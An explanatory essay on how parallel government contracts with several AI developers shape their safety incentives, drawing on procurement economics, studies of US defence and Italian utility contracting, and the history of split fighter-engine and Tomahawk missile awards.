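# How Government Contracts with Several AI Developers at Once Affect Their Safety Incentives

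## Why governments fund several developers, and why safety is hard to buy

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI developers at once: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) wants the same broad thing from all four, "agentic AI workflows", meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

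A government makes a parallel award when it contracts with two or more developers at the same time for the same or a closely similar capability. During the Second World War, US authorities backed five ways of producing fissile material for an atomic bomb and took four of them into production, as Scherer recounts in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Officials have since bought fighters, missiles, spacecraft and vaccines in similar ways, usually for reasons that have little to do with safety. They want a working product soon, at an acceptable price, without depending on one firm. The effect on how carefully developers work is a by-product, and few studies examine it directly.

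### The forms of parallel award

Parallel awards take four main forms, and these put different amounts of pressure on a supplier.

In the best-known form, several firms build prototypes and the government then gives the entire order to one of them, which is called a winner-take-all award. The F-22 and F-35 fighters each came out of a contest between two full-scale prototypes. In a more recent software example, the US Space Force hired four teams in September 2023 to prototype a command system for missile-warning satellites and planned a production award for 2028, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the audit office of Congress. Governments buy this way mainly to insure against technical failure, but they are protected only while the alternatives still exist. Acquisition Talk's *Staats testimony on prototyping and parallel undocumented development* (2018),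 a blog post on defence procurement, complains that Boeing's losing prototype in the F-35 contest gave the government no real protection during the 18 or more years of development after the fly-off.

A second source is an additional supplier the buyer pays for so that it does not depend on one firm. Buyers often do this to secure enough capacity. Olivia Letts, Jerry McGinn and Richard Beutel, writing for George Mason University (2023), point out that only one company could supply the rocket motor for the Javelin anti-tank missile when the war in Ukraine drove up demand. Buyers also want bargaining power, since they have little when there is no alternative supplier. Pentagon reforms of November 2025 require at least two qualified sources for critical components to reduce "vendor lock", as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Defense Acquisition System Reforms* (2025).

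A split award divides an order between suppliers in shares that the buyer can change each round. The US Air Force and Navy bought several types of missile this way in the 1980s, with a new split each year. A supplier that disappoints loses part of its business but can try to win it back. Buyers also hope for lower prices, although RAND's *Determining When Competition Is a Reasonable Strategy for the Production Phase* (2009) cautions that a second production source does not always save money.

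Finally, a buyer can keep a list of approved vendors who compete for orders as they come up. Defence consortia work roughly like this. The Space Enterprise Consortium, for example, has 629 members, most of them firms that do little traditional defence work. Membership guarantees no revenue, so firms have to keep winning orders.

### Nelson's case for paying more than once

The standard economic argument for parallel development comes from Richard Nelson, who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In a 1961 article, he illustrated it with an imaginary fighter aircraft, and Scherer reproduces the numbers.

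A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flight tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the expected cost is 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88. The second prototype therefore reduces the expected cost by $2 million and the expected time by about seven months.

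A third prototype costs more than it saves, but it brings the aircraft forward again. Nelson valued a month of delay at $1 million, and on that assumption three prototypes is the best number:

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
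| Four in parallel | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Scherer added the last row because Nelson never considered building one prototype, testing it, and starting a second only if the first turned out poor. That plan is the cheapest in the table and also the slowest. Scherer's other criticism is that a flat monthly charge is a crude measure of the cost of delay, because the buyer loses the stream of benefits from a finished system. The more valuable those benefits are, the more projects are worth running in parallel.

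So buyers fund parallel development largely to save time. This matters for safety because a buyer in enough of a hurry to fund several developers will probably also care a lot about schedule when choosing between them.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) gives three conditions under which the extra spending is worth it: the buyer wants a large technical advance, the buyer is very unsure which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The bomb project met at least the second condition. In December 1941 its planners rated centrifuges among the two best ways to separate uranium, but less than a year later they cancelled the centrifuge plant as unworkable. Advanced AI seems to fit the conditions too, and the government's share of the cost is low because the developers also build their models for commercial customers.

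### One success is enough, and so is one accident

Nelson's logic works because the buyer needs only one good result. If three developers work independently and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%.

Now suppose each developer also has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident during the contract. The probability that all three avoid one is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7%, so the chance of at least one accident is 14.3%, nearly three times the risk from a single developer. The buyer can discard two failed prototypes and use the third, but it can't undo an accident. To bring the combined risk down to 5%, each developer would have to cut its own risk to about 1.7%.

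The 14.3% figure depends on each firm carrying a fixed risk, however much work it does. If accidents come from use, splitting the same amount of work among three firms leaves the total risk roughly unchanged. A contract also adds risk only if it leads to systems or uses that would not otherwise exist. This limits how far the argument applies to AI, because the big developers would be training models with or without Pentagon contracts.

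The assumption that developers fail independently is also doubtful. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) observe in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that rival researchers often know the same possible approaches, because so much scientific knowledge is public. AI developers train similar kinds of model on overlapping data, so their failures are probably related.

If outcomes are perfectly correlated, the three developers succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success drops back to 50% and the chance of at least one accident to 5%, the same as with one developer. If all three share a single outcome half the time and are independent the other half, the chance of at least one success is about 69% and the chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%.

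Correlation helps safety in one respect, but it doesn't change the expected number of accidents, which is 0.15 in all of these cases. It makes accidents more likely to happen together. The probability that all three developers have an accident is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent and 1 in 20 if they are perfectly correlated. A buyer that suspends one supplier after an accident needs the others to be free of the same flaw. If their systems are correlated, it may have to suspend its backup too.

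### Why capability wins contracts more easily than safety

Before signing a contract, a buyer can learn a good deal about what an AI system can do by giving every bidder the same few hundred tasks and ranking the results. Serious accidents are rare, so they seldom show up in this kind of trial. If a developer has a 5% chance of an accident over the whole contract, a trial covering a tenth of the expected use has about a 99.5% chance of showing no accident. For a developer five times safer, the chance is about 99.9%, so the buyer could not tell the two apart.

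Safety is therefore a hard-to-verify quality, meaning that the buyer cannot reliably measure it when choosing or paying a supplier. Testers can try to provoke failures instead of waiting for accidents. The US Army did this with an upgraded howitzer, found that the gun tube could not survive repeated firing, and cancelled the programme before production. Engineers understand fairly well how guns fail under stress, but it is much less clear that an AI system's failures in the field will resemble the ones testers thought to look for.

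Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a buyer who pays for a task it can measure and hopes for another that it can't. Their example is a home renovation, where the owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. Time spent on one leaves less for the other, and both are equally tiring. The contractor will do some work for a fixed fee and does not mind how to divide it between the two. A job done without care is worth nothing to the owner.

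Now the owner adds a bonus for punctuality. Only the hours spent on speed earn anything, so the contractor spends none on care and the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this setting has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

That result is extreme because the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes. In a more general version, the right reward for the measured task depends on B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂), and is reduced further for risk. B₁ is the value to the buyer of a little more measured effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. It is positive when the two tasks compete, so the buyer should weaken the reward, and negative when they help each other, in which case a stronger reward benefits both.

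Both situations occur in AI. Getting a model to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful and less likely to do damage. But months of testing before release use staff, computing power and time that could go into the next model. Strong rewards for capability threaten this kind of testing much more than they threaten safety work that also makes models more useful.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has no rival suppliers, so it does not directly show that parallel awards make things worse. But competition can reward the measured task just as the bonus does. A small lead on a measured test may decide the entire order under a winner-take-all award, but only part of it under a split award. The model also suggests that a buyer can reduce the problem by weakening the reward for the measured task, giving the two tasks to different people, or imposing rules instead of paying for results. One such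 rule is a safety floor, a minimum requirement that a supplier must meet to be eligible for award or payment.

Developers pay for only part of the harm their accidents cause, because many of the victims may have no contract with them and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If developers paid for all of it, they would take care without being asked, and the difficulty of buying safety would matter little. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and cost the developer $1 billion. Extra testing that lowers the chance of an accident from 5% to 3% prevents $200 million of expected harm but saves the developer only $20 million. If the testing costs $50 million, the developer has a financial reason to skip it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a familiar example from Greenwald and Stiglitz, in which homeowners with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires.

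Having several suppliers could strengthen safety incentives, because a government can more easily threaten to leave one after an accident if it has others to turn to. This threat shifts more of the loss onto the careless firm. How much it helps depends on whether officials can tell who was careless and are willing to act on it.

### Accident safety and limits on use

People use "safety" to mean two things in arguments about military AI. Accident safety is how unlikely a system is to fail or act in ways that harm its users or third parties. Limits on use are restrictions a developer places on what a customer may do with its system. A well-tested system may have no such restrictions, and a developer may not want anyone to use a targeting system even if it works perfectly.

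The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy directs officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). This language lets the government use a system for any legal purpose, whatever the developer's own policies say. It does not lower any testing requirement, but it can raise the risk of an accident when the developer had forbidden a use because its system was not reliable enough for it.

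### Other transaction agreements

The type of contract affects how much about safety a buyer can put in writing. Ordinary US federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which comes with standard terms and conditions. Other transaction agreements fall outside those rules. According to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), Congress first allowed the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to use them in 1989, and the defence act for fiscal year 2015 allowed prototype projects to move into production without another competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* notes that these agreements are still legally binding contracts, but the two sides negotiate the terms more or less from scratch. Those terms include rights over inventions, because the usual statute does not apply, according to *The Rise of OTA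 in Defense Contracting* by the law firm PilieroMazza.

The Pentagon's spending commitments under these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programmes on the department's software pathway. Arms Control Today reported in *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* that the department has even used one to seek prototypes for a nuclear-capable cruise missile.

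*Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (10 U.S.C. § 4022) sets the conditions for prototype agreements. A project can qualify if a "nontraditional" defence contractor, a label GAO applies to Microsoft, plays a significant part. If the project is expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, it needs a written finding that the agreement is essential to its success. The government may give the participants the production contract without a new competition if it chose them competitively and they complete the prototype successfully.

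That last rule affects safety incentives because the contest for a large production order may in effect be over by the end of the prototype stage, when officials have seen plenty of what the systems can do but accidents have had little time to happen. Section 4022 contains no safety test of its own. An official can write one into the definition of a successful prototype, and that freedom is an advantage of these agreements, but no standard clause will fill the gap if the official leaves the test out or the developer bargains it away. In GAO's sample of 18 weapons programmes, ten moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for production. Officials cited better protections and more insight into costs, but they were worried about overpaying rather than accidents.

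### Three questions to ask of each case

Missiles, space capsules, vaccines and AI models differ in many ways, but the same three questions are worth asking about each of them:

- Do developers cut corners on safety because a rival is competing for the same money?
- Do they share what they learn about hazards, with each other or through the buyer?
- Do they coordinate against the buyer?

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests that developers will cut corners on safety when capability is easy to measure, safety is not, and the two compete for the same resources.

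Funding several developers could either discourage or encourage them to share what they learn. A developer that reports a hazard helps its rivals and may look worse when the next contract is awarded. But contracts can require sharing. From the 1960s, the US military made its semiconductor suppliers develop second sources and exchange technical details and manufacturing knowledge. Acquisition Talk describes rival design teams correcting each other's errors, sometimes with the government as go-between. However, sharing can also make the developers' systems so similar that they have the same unnoticed flaws.

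Coordination is a risk because these markets are so small. Burnett and Kovacic (1989), in *Reform of United States Weapons Acquisition Policy*, describe weapons buying as "managed" competition that can at best resemble a market with two or a few sellers, and they cite early accounts of contractors who may have rigged bids and divided up awards. Suppliers may also coordinate tacitly, competing less aggressively without any agreement because each expects the others to do the same. The buyer usually faces higher prices or worse terms as a result. Tacit coordination could also improve safety, if each developer rejects a dangerous contract term because it expects its rivals to reject it too.

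## More bidders for small US defence contracts: lower prices, worse performance

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of competition on the quality of government work, because officials seek more bids for some kinds of job than for others. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, avoided this problem by using a US rule on advertising small contracts. They studied about 86,000 purchases by the Army, Navy and Air Force.

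### The $25,000 rule

Since October 2001, federal officials have had to advertise on a government website any contract they expect to exceed $25,000. For smaller contracts the website is optional, and a notice on the office bulletin board is enough. Officials can also claim exemptions for larger contracts, for example on national security grounds. The rule therefore raises the share of contracts advertised on the website from roughly 30% just below $25,000 to 50% just above.

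A $24,000 contract is much like a $26,000 one, and no other relevant regulation changes at $25,000. If cost overruns suddenly become more common above that threshold, advertising is the likely reason. Crossing the threshold changes whether a contract is advertised in only about one case in five, so the effect of advertising a contract is about five times the jump at the threshold. The share of contracts with an overrun jumps by about 1.4 percentage points, which implies that advertising a contract raises its chance of an overrun by about 7 points.

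Some officials avoid the rule by estimating a job just below the threshold, at $24,900 for example, which could bias this comparison. But Carril and colleagues found only a modest excess of contracts just below the threshold, and their results barely changed when they accounted for it.

The sample covers competitively awarded contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000 in fiscal years 2015 to 2019, excluding research and development. They were typically fixed-price purchases of goods or services such as computer equipment, medical supplies or maintenance, and the work was due to last 54 days on average. Officials almost always chose the lowest quote that met the specification. Contracts drew 3.5 offers on average, and a quarter drew only one.

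### Cheaper bids and more overruns

Advertising a contract brought in about 60% more bids and lowered the price at award by 6%, or nearly $1,500 for a contract at the threshold. It also raised the likelihood of a cost overrun by about 7 percentage points and of a delay by about 8. Only about one contract in ten had an overrun to begin with, so the increase in overruns is large.

Performance worsened mainly in services and complex work. Carril and colleagues rated the complexity of each product category by how much its smaller contracts usually overran. Fuel and lumber were rated simple, while medical services and running a facility were rated complex. Advertising cut prices by 4% in the simplest quarter of contracts, with no detectable harm to performance. It cut prices by 9.6% in the most complex quarter, but that quarter accounts for the rise in overruns and delays.

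An order for an AI system is more like the complex quarter, since the buyer can't list in advance everything the system will have to handle. Overruns and delays correlate with officials' quality ratings on large IT contracts, which suggests that they reflect more than bad luck with budgets. But their link to safety is weaker. An overrun doesn't mean that the system will cause an accident, and a delay may even be a good sign if the supplier is spending the time on testing.

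The result may also depend on how much competition there already was. Coviello and Mariniello (2014) studied a similar advertising rule in Italy and found more bids and lower prices, but no increase in delays. Carril and colleagues note that the Italian auctions already had 36 bidders on average and gained about three, while the American ones had 3.5 and gained about two. The Italian auctions also excluded very low bids, which may have kept out the firms most likely to perform badly. In number of bidders, a contest between a handful of AI developers is closer to the American case.

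### Different firms won

Extra competition could harm performance by bringing in worse firms or by pushing the same firms to do worse work. To separate the two effects, Carril and colleagues compared contracts won by the same firm, using about 69,000 contracts from firms that had won enough of them to compare.

| Effect of advertising on | All winners compared | Same firm compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
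| Chance of a cost overrun | +7.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Chance of a delay | +5.0 points | −1.3 points |
| Number of offers | +2.3 | +2.1 |

Firms faced about as many extra rivals in the second comparison as in the first, but their performance did not measurably change. But winners of advertised contracts were 14% less likely to be small businesses, were based about 60% farther from the buying office, and were more often foreign or new. Carril and colleagues conclude that advertising mainly let in firms that bid low and then performed poorly.

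This channel matters much less for advanced AI. There are few leading developers, and officials know them and choose them in advance, so parallel awards do not attract many unknown low bidders. The channel would matter more if the government opened its AI contracts to hundreds of new vendors.

The study is much less informative about whether a given firm becomes less careful when it has rivals, which is the important question for the leading developers. The same-firm estimate for overruns is 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.9. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a small improvement to an increase of nearly 8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no corner-cutting to quite a lot.

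Carril and colleagues also built a model of the bidding, in which 77% of the extra overruns occur because a different type of firm wins. The other 23% occur because, within each type, the firms with the lowest costs at the bidding stage tend to have larger overruns later, and stronger competition makes them more likely to win. This split can't settle the question either, because the model assumes that firms don't choose how well they perform and draws each firm's overruns from a fixed distribution for its type.

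### Fitting competition to the job

The model is more useful for working out when extra bidders are worth having. The buyer's final cost is the award price multiplied by one plus the overrun rate. Suppose advertising cuts a $25,000 bid to $23,500 but raises the expected overrun from 2% to 10%. The final cost then rises from $25,500 to $25,850. In Carril and colleagues' simulations, advertising lowers the final cost of simple purchases and raises it for more complex ones.

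One remedy is to let officials decide when to advertise. This works only moderately well, because they pay more attention to the price at award than to what happens afterwards. An expected price cut of 10% makes an official 3.7 percentage points more likely to advertise, but a 10% increase in expected overruns makes the official only 0.4 points less likely to do so. Carril and colleagues suggest that some officials never deal with the consequences, because in some agencies different staff award and manage contracts. An office that picks an AI model on price and test scores, then hands it to others to run, could easily have the same bias.

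In the simulations, the better policy is to advertise nearly all of the simplest purchases and progressively fewer of the more complex ones. This would save about 1.5% compared with the current rule, or $104 million a year across the Pentagon's competitive contracts below $250,000. The calculation covers only money, so if poor work also injured people outside the contract, the best amount of competition for complex jobs would presumably be lower still.

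### Suppliers with something to lose

If open competition works badly for complex jobs, a buyer might do better with a few suppliers it knows. Calzolari and Spagnolo (2009), in *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening*, work out when this is true. In their model, a buyer needs the same task done repeatedly and holds an auction each time to find the cheapest supplier. The buyer can see the quality of the work but can't prove it in court, so it can't enforce a contract that demands high quality. It can, however, refuse to invite a bad supplier back.

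Suppliers will do good work only if the future business is worth more to them than skimping now. In the simplest version, with one-period contracts and no bonuses or fees, the condition is

(β × π) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ c

Here β is a supplier's chance of winning any auction, π is its expected profit if it wins, δ is how much it values next period's money relative to this period's, and c is what it saves by skimping. Extra bidders reduce β, and they also reduce π because the winner has to beat closer rivals.

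Suppose suppliers' costs are spread evenly over a range of $30 million and δ is 0.9. With two suppliers, each expects to earn $5 million per auction, and its future business is worth $45 million. That value falls to $22.5 million with three suppliers and $9 million with five. If careful work costs an extra $20 million, suppliers will do it when there are two or three of them, but not when there are five. Open competition then has a second drawback, because a firm that plans to skimp can underbid an honest one.

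The more a buyer cares about quality, the fewer suppliers it should invite, and only one if quality is crucial. It should also offer shorter contracts, so that the next decision comes sooner. Calzolari and Spagnolo cite Toyota, which keeps a small, stable group of trusted suppliers, gives the best performers a larger share of orders and replaces those that fail.

The advice changes when only a few capable suppliers exist, as in advanced AI. The buyer may then do best to invite all of them and promise a bonus for good work. Inviting all of them makes the promise credible, because the buyer would have no spare supplier to replace one it drove away by breaking its word. Public bodies often can't pay discretionary bonuses, though, and without them the case for a smaller group becomes stronger again.

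*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that the fear of losing future orders can improve safety. It studies Acea, a utility in Rome that hires firms to maintain its electricity grid. In 2007 Acea's inspectors began checking 136 safety and quality items at work sites. A few months later Acea told suppliers that their scores would count for 25% of the points in future auctions, with price making up the rest. Compliance rose from 25% of the items to more than 80% before the first such auction, and later reached 90%.

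Nearly all of the existing suppliers improved, so in this case the same firms did change their behaviour. Acea paid almost nothing extra for the improvement, and Andreyanov and colleagues estimate that the safety gains were worth €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year. But the suppliers' profits fell, and their opposition eventually led Acea to drop the scheme.

The Acea evidence is closer to the AI question than the Pentagon purchases are, because it measures safety and tracks how individual firms responded. But Acea's inspectors had a checklist, and suppliers improved most on the items that carried the most weight, which is much less useful if the list doesn't capture what makes a site safe. Officials have no equally reliable checklist for the accident safety of an advanced AI model, and without one they have no sound basis for the threat of exclusion in Calzolari and Spagnolo's model.

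Even a buyer that can see bad work may be unable to act on it. Calzolari, Felli and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and Complexity in Vertical Relationships*, surveyed German vehicle makers and their largest suppliers about individual parts. Where the two sides trusted each other more, there were fewer quality problems, but only for simpler parts. Calzolari and colleagues suggest this is because the supplier of a complex part is expensive to replace, which gives it the stronger bargaining position. They think the same may be true in defence and aerospace. In AI, how hard a supplier is to replace probably depends on the use. An office can switch chatbots fairly easily, but removing a model built into its planning systems is much harder.

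Contracting with several suppliers at once could help here by keeping a replacement ready. Calzolari and Spagnolo do not consider this possibility, because the buyer in their model uses only one supplier at a time.

### Closeness also helps suppliers collude

A small group of suppliers who meet often and have future profits to protect can also rig bids more easily. In Calzolari and Spagnolo's model, the suppliers take turns winning. The cheapest one bids high, and the others bid higher or stay out. Any supplier could win today's contract by undercutting the agreed bid, but it would then face real competition in every later auction. With fewer suppliers, each can expect a bigger share of the collusive profits, so it has more to lose by undercutting the others. Shorter contracts also make collusion easier to sustain, because the next payoff comes sooner. The steps a buyer takes to protect quality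 therefore make collusion easier.

Calzolari and Spagnolo add that a buyer may gain from letting suppliers collude if quality matters enough and the buyer has no better way to make future business valuable to them. Collusion raises suppliers' future profits, which gives them more to lose and so a stronger reason to do good work.

The same could hold for AI developers that sell repeatedly to one government, but only for kinds of quality where officials can observe and punish failures. If officials can't observe safety, collusion would raise the price without giving developers more reason to be careful. The threat of losing the government's business is also weaker against a company that earns most of its money from commercial customers.

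## Fighter engines and missiles: splitting production between two suppliers

Acea's contractors became safer when inspectors scored their work and the scores affected the next auction. The US Air Force tried something similar on a much larger scale in the 1980s, when it split its orders for fighter engines between two companies and changed the split every year. The Air Force was unhappy with the safety of its existing engine as well as the cost.

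### An engine that met its specification

In 1970 Pratt and Whitney beat General Electric (GE) to the contract for the F-15's engine, the F100. The Air Force later chose a version of the same engine for the F-16. It cared most about thrust, and required the F100 to produce eight times its own weight in thrust, double the ratio of the best earlier fighter engines. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm, 1993), a RAND case study, recounts that Pratt's engineers warned early on that the engine would be expensive to maintain, and that officials told them to worry about that later. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that the Air Force also made many concessions on schedule and testing.

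The F100 reached its thrust target and entered service in 1974 with two serious faults. The first was stall-stagnation, in which the airflow through the compressor broke down in some flight conditions and did not recover, so the pilot had to shut the engine down and restart it in the air. An F-15 could rely on its second engine during the restart, but the F-16 has only one. *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis, 2011) reports that stalls led to the loss of several F-15s. The second fault was that the engine wore out quickly, partly because pilots used the extra power to fly in new ways and moved the throttle much more often than the designers had expected.

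Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits this history well. The buyer pushed hard for thrust, which it could measure immediately, and put off durability, which would only become clear over years of use. The original contest between Pratt and GE did nothing to prevent this.

When the Air Force asked Pratt to fix the faults, Pratt answered that it had met the specification and would do the work for full payment. As the only supplier for both fighters, it was in a strong position to insist on this. GE had spent at least $20 million of its own money on a demonstration engine based on its B-1 bomber engine. In February 1979 the Air Force gave GE a $79.7 million contract to develop it further. According to Rodriguez, nobody at that stage thought GE's engine would compete for orders, and the main purpose was to threaten Pratt with competition.

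Pratt responded to the threat of competition by lobbying Congress to cut GE's funding, which turned more Air Force officials against Pratt. It changed its behaviour and its management only after GE won a large order. This suggests that a buyer may not be able to discipline a supplier just by having an alternative it hasn't bought from.

Developing GE's new engine, the F110, cost about $330 million, and improving the F100 cost the Air Force another $227 million. Both firms modified engines they already had. The Air Force would have expected to pay about $1.5 billion for a completely new design, so creating a second source was unusually cheap.

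### A new split every year

The Air Force made its first split award in February 1984. Rodriguez gives the numbers for each year's order:

| Fiscal year | GE engines | Pratt engines | GE's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 1986 | 184 | 159 | 54% |
| 1987 | 205 | 160 | 56% |
| 1988 | 147 | 181 | 45% |
| 1989 | 100 | 159 | 39% |
| 1990 | 39 | 70 | 36% |

Pratt recovered by offering lower prices and treating its customer better. Over the six years the two firms sold almost the same number of engines, 795 and 769.

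The Air Force also demanded warranties that would make a firm pay if its engines fell short of the performance it had promised. A warranty's price can be better evidence of quality than a sales pitch, because a firm that expects few failures can charge less for cover. In the first offers, Pratt wanted $53 million to cover about $130 million worth of engines, or 41% of their price, while GE asked for about 5%, according to *Competition in Defense Acquisitions* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Arendt, 2009).

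That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the engines. Camm explains that Pratt priced its offer to win the whole order. If the Air Force bought any engines from GE, Pratt charged more for its own engines and especially for their warranty, so the warranty's price reflected a bargaining tactic as well as expected failures. People who worked on the engines told Camm that the warranties did not change the designs, but they thought the warranties helped by showing the buyer how each firm expected its engine to perform.

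The Air Force accepted a much higher price from Pratt to keep both firms as suppliers. This strengthened its position in the constant small negotiations that follow any big contract. Officials could often get changes at no charge, or trade one change for another on better terms.

Both firms eventually understood, however, that the Air Force valued competition too much to drop either one. GE became less responsive after its early success. A buyer with only two suppliers can threaten to give one less work, but it can't easily threaten to drop that supplier entirely. Cutting a supplier's yearly share is therefore a milder punishment than exclusion, but the threat is easier to believe.

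### Did rivalry make the engines safer?

Both new engines were much more reliable than the one they replaced. Camm reproduces these figures from a 1986 source:

| Measure | Old F100 | GE's F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall-stagnations per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Pump failures per 100,000 flight hours | 0.9 | 0.05–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
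| Life of the hottest parts, in throttle cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |

The first operational squadrons received the engines in 1986, so these numbers can reflect very little ordinary service. The improvements are still large, and both Pratt and GE made them.

The Air Force measured reliability and took it into account in the next order, but the yearly contest came too late to explain the figures in the table. Both firms had already begun full-scale development when the Air Force issued the first draft of the competition's rules in December 1982. According to Camm, their work did not change much as the competition went on, and they had finished proving the engines by the end of 1985.

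Expecting a contest could have had the same effect earlier. GE designed its engine to address the Air Force's complaints about the F100. But some of the progress had other causes. GE had been making the bomber engine more durable because the B-1's new low-altitude mission involved many more throttle movements. Pratt had been extending the F100's life since 1979 through the kind of improvement programme that the Air Force funds for every engine in its fleet. The government also paid for most of the development on both sides, and funding had been the main obstacle to agreement with Pratt from the start.

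The firms even had a reason to resist making engines more reliable, because they sold the spare parts. Air Force officials told Camm that competition alone could not overcome this resistance. Both firms resisted fully using a new Air Force method for designing engines, in which engineers assume that every part can fail. The engineers estimate how long a small crack in a critical part would take to become dangerous, and they schedule an inspection at half that time. Camm thinks the firms would probably not have applied the method fully without officials who understood it so well.

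The Air Force had also tightened its tests. Engineers ran engines on the ground through the throttle movements of a typical mission, repeatedly, to compress years of wear into a shorter test. An engine now had to survive about half its expected life in this test before limited production, and its full expected life before full production. This was in effect a minimum safety standard for both firms, regardless of which was ahead. After delivery, the Air Force flew some of the first F-16s with the GE engine more intensively than the rest, so that problems would appear in those planes first.

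Camm found nobody with quantitative evidence of what the competition achieved. The history suggests that having a rival made Pratt more willing to fix faults that its customer had already identified, could count, and would pay to remove. It is much weaker evidence that rivalry leads a firm to look for hazards its customer doesn't know about.

Accident figures are also inconclusive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Viper Crash Rate is Up, Again* gives a rate of 3.85 serious F-16 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2001, with the engine as the main cause, and 3.18 in 2007, when the Air Force blamed several crashes on pilots. Both years are long after the split awards began, and the figures do not separate older engines from newer ones. They do show that engine failures remained an important cause of crashes for many years. A proper test would compare accident rates for the same aircraft with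 each engine, before and after 1984.

Advocates of second sources also often cite the Tomahawk cruise missile. At first McDonnell Douglas made the guidance system and General Dynamics made the airframe. From 1982 the Navy's programme office had each firm build complete missiles, guaranteed each at least 30% of the yearly order, and awarded the other 40% on performance. Reliability rose from 80% to 97%, according to Gansler and colleagues.

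But the reform also changed who was responsible for failures. Before, neither company was responsible for the whole missile, so each could blame a failure on the other's half. Afterwards, each was responsible for every missile it delivered. That change alone could explain a good part of the improvement, and a buyer could make it with a single supplier.

The Tomahawk office also made the two rivals teach each other how to build their halves of the missile, which neither had much reason to do voluntarily. Without such a requirement, using a second supplier may discourage firms from sharing technology. *A Review of the Literature* (Washington, 1997) describes a 1989 discussion among defence cost analysts, who thought firms were sharing less technology with each other because they might soon be competing. It also mentions Elliott's 1990 study of spare parts, which found no significant difference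 in quality after the buyer moved from a single supplier to competition.

A second engine design can protect a fleet even if neither firm becomes more careful, because a serious flaw in one engine grounds only some of the aircraft. GE and Pratt started from separate designs, but the two Tomahawk makers worked from the same drawings, so both could easily have reproduced the same design error.

In AI, competition for the next order might well reduce the failures that officials can count, such as forbidden actions a system takes during a trial, but it would not reduce rare and unfamiliar failures, because officials have no equivalent of the engine ground test.

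### What a second supplier has to save

Keeping two suppliers costs money, and governments usually justify it by predicting lower prices. For a long time the standard estimate was that competition saves 25%. Gansler and colleagues reproduce a table that lists this figure for Scherer in 1964, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in 1965 and RAND in 1968. The table doesn't show how many weapons any of the three estimates was based on, and they may well be one estimate that people repeated. Later studies in the table put the savings at anywhere from 12% to 52%.

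Washington reviewed this literature and concluded that savings are "probably far less than 25 percent". Most early studies looked at small systems and electronic components and left out much of the cost of creating competition, such as new tooling and training the second firm. Estimates for the same weapon also differ. They range from a saving of 1% to a loss of 71% for one version of the Sidewinder missile, and from a saving of 9% to one of 48% for the TOW anti-tank missile.

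RAND instead uses a method it calls required cost reduction. The analyst works out how far prices would have to fall for the second source to pay for itself, then checks whether past competitions have achieved a cut of that size. A hypothetical weapon from Harrison (2012), in *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, shows how hard this test can be to meet. The buyer wants 100 units. Development costs $2,000 and the first unit costs $1,000, but because workers learn as they go, the unit cost falls by 15% each time output doubles.

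A single firm would build all 100 units for about $44,400 before profit. If two firms build 50 each, each firm's output doubles one fewer time, so the average unit costs 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as much. Production then costs $52,200, and developing the second design adds another $2,000. The buyer is $9,800 worse off than with one supplier, so competition has to cut the production bill by about 19% for the buyer to break even.

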